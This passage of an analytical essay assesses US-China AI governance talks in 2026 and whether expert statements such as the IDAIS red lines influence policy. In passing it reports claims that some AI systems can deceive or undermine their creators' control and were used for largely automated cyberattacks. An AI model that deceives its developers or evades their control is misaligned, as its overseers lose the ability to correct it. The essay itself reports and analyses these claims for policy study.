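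Because China is outside the network, a more serious risk is that China and the West will write their testing rules in separate groups. In July 2026 a Chinese government academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. In June the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Tanner and colleagues still found that participants in a discussion of these meetings saw growing agreement about the risks themselves, partly because they had all read the same international reports.

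### Official talks in late 2026

Li argues in an essay that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. The point about official cooperation is out of date. Li predicted that the two governments might not agree on any framework for AI cooperation under Trump, but they have since started official talks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks then lapsed. In May 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue, and Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The governments held the first session in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

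At the September summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and create the channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

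On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be the first official exchange on testing, the subject where personal contact probably helps most. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In AsiaOne's report, Bessent's account of the meeting mentions the agreement on humans in military decisions but no exchange on testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

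The rule about human control has lasted surprisingly well. Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons in 2024, and in 2026 a very different American president extended it to major military operations. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had discussed AI and national security since 2019, so experts may have made agreement easier. But generals in both countries have their own reasons not to hand decisions to a machine, which makes this an easy norm to keep. It also includes no way to verify compliance.

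### Whether signed statements change anything

The evidence for Li's other claim, that research cooperation grew, is mostly meetings and documents. The dialogues continued, and the early IDAIS statements gained signatories each time. In 2024, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* cited the Beijing session as proof that scientists could keep talking despite the rivalry. However, Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties recognise shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The dialogues are nearly all coordination, and counts of joint papers show no comparable growth.

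The Beijing red lines are the clearest test of whether a statement binds anyone. In March 2024 the signatories wanted to prohibit AI that could deceive its creators or conduct cyberattacks. Sixteen months later the Shanghai statement said some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The Singapore Consensus reports that people used an Anthropic model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Companies kept developing such models, and no government punished them for crossing red lines that had no legal force.

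Later measurements are also discouraging for the IDAIS statements, which emphasise loss of control most. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The sceptics of expert influence would predict roughly this pattern. Companies have commercial reasons to stop customers from misusing a chatbot, which brings lawsuits and bad publicity, but much weaker reasons to prevent a failure that may be years away.

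The statements may still have been useful. Adler's strategists needed more than a decade to get from their first arguments to a treaty, and the first IDAIS session took place only three years ago. Testing for dangerous abilities has also spread to both sides since 2022. But it probably spread mainly because people read one another's published frameworks and intermediaries such as Concordia AI adapted them, while the joint statements made such testing respectable.

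The incident channel will soon provide a better test of the experts' influence, because officials need a definition of a serious AI incident and researchers in both countries have spent years agreeing on terms. If the governments adopt a definition that the dialogues produced, outsiders will be able to trace the experts' effect on policy. If officials write their own, or leave the term vague so that neither side ever has to report anything, the evidence will favour the sceptics.
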